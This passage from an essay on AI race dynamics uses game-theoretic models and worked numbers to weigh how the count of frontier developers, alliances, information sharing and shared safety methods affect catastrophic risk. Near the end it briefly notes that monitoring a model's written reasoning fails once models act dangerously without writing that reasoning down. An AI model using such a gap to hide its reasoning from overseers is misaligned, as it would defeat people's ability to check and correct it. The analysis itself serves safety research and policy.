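The result is most sensitive to the probability of spin-offs. Raising that probability from its low to its high value, with everything else at its central value, raises the expected change from zero to +1.1. Doing the same for each of the other routes moves it by about 0.9. The choice of cut-off matters more than any of these, since today's count is two or three developers with a three-month cut-off and at least nine with a twelve-month cut-off.

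The group's membership is much less stable than its size. If the 14 cases were independent, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one of them happened, but they are linked. A cloud company that builds a leading model may want its chips back from the developer it supplies, so one company could enter as another leaves. The count would then stay at seven, but the departing company's safety knowledge might be lost.

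### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model of how competition affects caution. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

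Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between the teams. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, and that e is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.3. The follower can beat that only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would give it an expected value below 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, so the follower has no reason to overtake.

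If the leader tried to be more careful and chose 0.6, its score would fall to 0.2. The follower could then win with a safety level of almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 it would get by losing. The leader therefore stops at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general, the leader's safety level is

s = (leader's capability − closest rival's capability) / e

up to a maximum of 1.

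If a third team with a capability of 0.7 joins, the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17, and the chance of disaster rises to 83%. But a third team with a capability of 0.4 would change nothing, because the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over its closest rival.

By this reasoning, a newcomer six months behind Anthropic and OpenAI adds much less danger than one level with them. The gap at the top is already small. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, but as of July no later model had led for much more than three months.

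A loosening alliance can also make the race more dangerous without adding a competitor. If the two teams in the example became more hostile and e rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. Shared ownership should have the opposite effect. Microsoft still owns part of OpenAI and profits if OpenAI succeeds, so it has less reason to take risks to beat OpenAI than a company with no stake.

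### What the teams know about each other

Those two teams knew each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. Each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

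With n teams, the best choices are as follows, again up to a maximum of 1:

- If no team knows any capability, every team chooses s = μ / (n × e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (1 + e × (n − 1)).
- If every capability is public, the leader chooses its lead divided by e, as before.

With e at 0.6, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 |
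|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 17% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 58% | 75% | 2% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 48% | 72% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting its own safety, and the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer behind. The second row shows an exception. When capability mostly decides the race and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two, because the best of five is probably very capable and can take full precautions while still expecting to win. Extra teams can also improve safety when hostility is very low.

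In every column, the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, is the safest or tied for safest. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to catch up. But AI developers test their own models constantly, so this case cannot apply to them. The realistic choice is between the other two rows, where making capabilities public lowers the chance of disaster when μ is 1 and raises it when μ is 6.

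The same is true of what partners reveal to each other. Embedded engineers and shared forecasts give a cloud company a good idea of how strong its partner's next model will be. When the alliance loosens, the company loses that information. If the partner is far ahead, the company may then waste effort and cut corners in a race it could not win. If the two are nearly level, not knowing may keep both calmer. Public benchmarks limit the effect of this loss, because they show everyone how strong a model is within days of its release.

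Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model, so the most capable team does not always win. They find the same two opposite effects. Risk falls if rivals discover they are far apart and rises if they discover they are close.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applies this kind of model to countries racing to develop a risky technology. The leader may cut corners to stay in front, while a laggard has little chance of winning with a careful design and may gain most by gambling on a less safe one. A long lead can therefore reduce the leader's incentive to cut corners without reducing anyone else's.

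### When safety knowledge speeds up development

So far, the teams have only had to choose how much safety to give up for speed. If a former partner passes on a better safety method, that choice changes because going fast becomes less dangerous. *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) finds that developers may respond to better safety knowledge by pushing harder for performance, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. This would cancel part of the benefit.

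Suppose a developer can build its next model slowly, at medium speed or fast. A faster release earns more if nothing goes wrong, but an accident would wipe out the profit. Then a rival shares a method that halves the chance of an accident at every speed.

| Speed | Profit without an accident | Chance of an accident before sharing | Expected profit before | Chance of an accident after sharing | Expected profit after |
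|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $100 million | 8% | $92.0 million | 4% | $96.0 million |
| Medium | $104 million | 12% | $91.5 million | 6% | $97.8 million |
| Fast | $105 million | 20% | $84.0 million | 10% | $94.5 million |

Before the method is shared, the developer does best by going slowly and accepts an 8% chance of an accident. After it is shared, the developer does best at medium speed, where the chance is 6%. The method could have cut the risk by four percentage points, but it cuts it by only two because the developer speeds up.

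The effect can even be large enough to raise the risk of an accident. Suppose medium speed earned $108 million and carried an 18% chance of an accident, which the new method halved to 9%. The developer would still start out slow, with an 8% risk, and would still switch to medium speed after receiving the method, so the risk would rise from 8% to 9%. If the developer has competitors, each may speed up further because the others have.

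Something like this has probably happened already. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed methods for training AI on people's ratings, partly to make it follow human intentions. These methods also helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of customers, and other companies hurried to release their own chatbots.

Sharing safety knowledge is still worthwhile in most cases, because some of the benefit remains. But a method that makes a model safer lets its developer go faster, while a warning that the model is more dangerous than the developer thought gives the developer a reason to slow down. The short warnings that rivals are most willing to exchange may therefore do more good than their modest content suggests.

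Safety frameworks can have a similar effect. Microsoft's framework requires it to bring each danger down to medium, so if a former partner teaches it a better safeguard, it can reach that level sooner and release earlier at the same risk. To turn better methods into lower risk, a developer would have to tighten its limits as its methods improved.

### The case for more developers

The race models assume that the race ends when one team wins, but AI development has not worked that way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each held the lead at some point since late 2025, and losing it for a few months did not put any of them out of business. A developer that expects another chance has less reason to take risks to win now. The models fit better if somebody is about to build an AI that can quickly improve itself, because a lead of a few months might then be decisive.

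They also treat safety purely as a cost, although it can help sell models when customers have several developers to choose from. Competition for customers pushes developers to fix faults that customers can see, but it does little about a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, which most customers never encounter.

More developers can mean more checking. But if two equally good teams, working independently, together find 91% of a model's dangerous faults, a third such team would raise that only to about 97%. Teams that learned their methods from the same alliance may also miss the same faults. The checking also depends on rivals being able to test each other's models, and when OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, they tested only models that had already been released.

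Different developers can also try different approaches to safety. If all of them relied on reading a model's written reasoning, they would all lose that safeguard once models could do dangerous things without writing their reasoning down. A developer that had studied what happens inside the model would have another method to offer. Spin-offs may be especially useful, since people often leave because their employer won't pursue an idea.

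The strongest reason to want several developers is probably that a single one would have too much power. It could decide alone which governments and companies had access to the most capable AI. Its staff would also have less power to object. Jan Leike left OpenAI over safety and continued the same research at Anthropic, but an employee of a monopoly would have to give up the work. Two or three developers would prevent most of these problems, so this is a weaker argument for having a seventh or an eighth.

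On the other hand, each new developer is one more organisation that can have an accident, even if nobody is racing. If each of seven developers had an independent 2% chance of a catastrophic accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in a year would be 13%. An eighth developer with a 1% chance would raise it to 14%, and one with a 6% chance would raise it to 18%. At these rates, how safely the newcomer works matters more than having one more developer.
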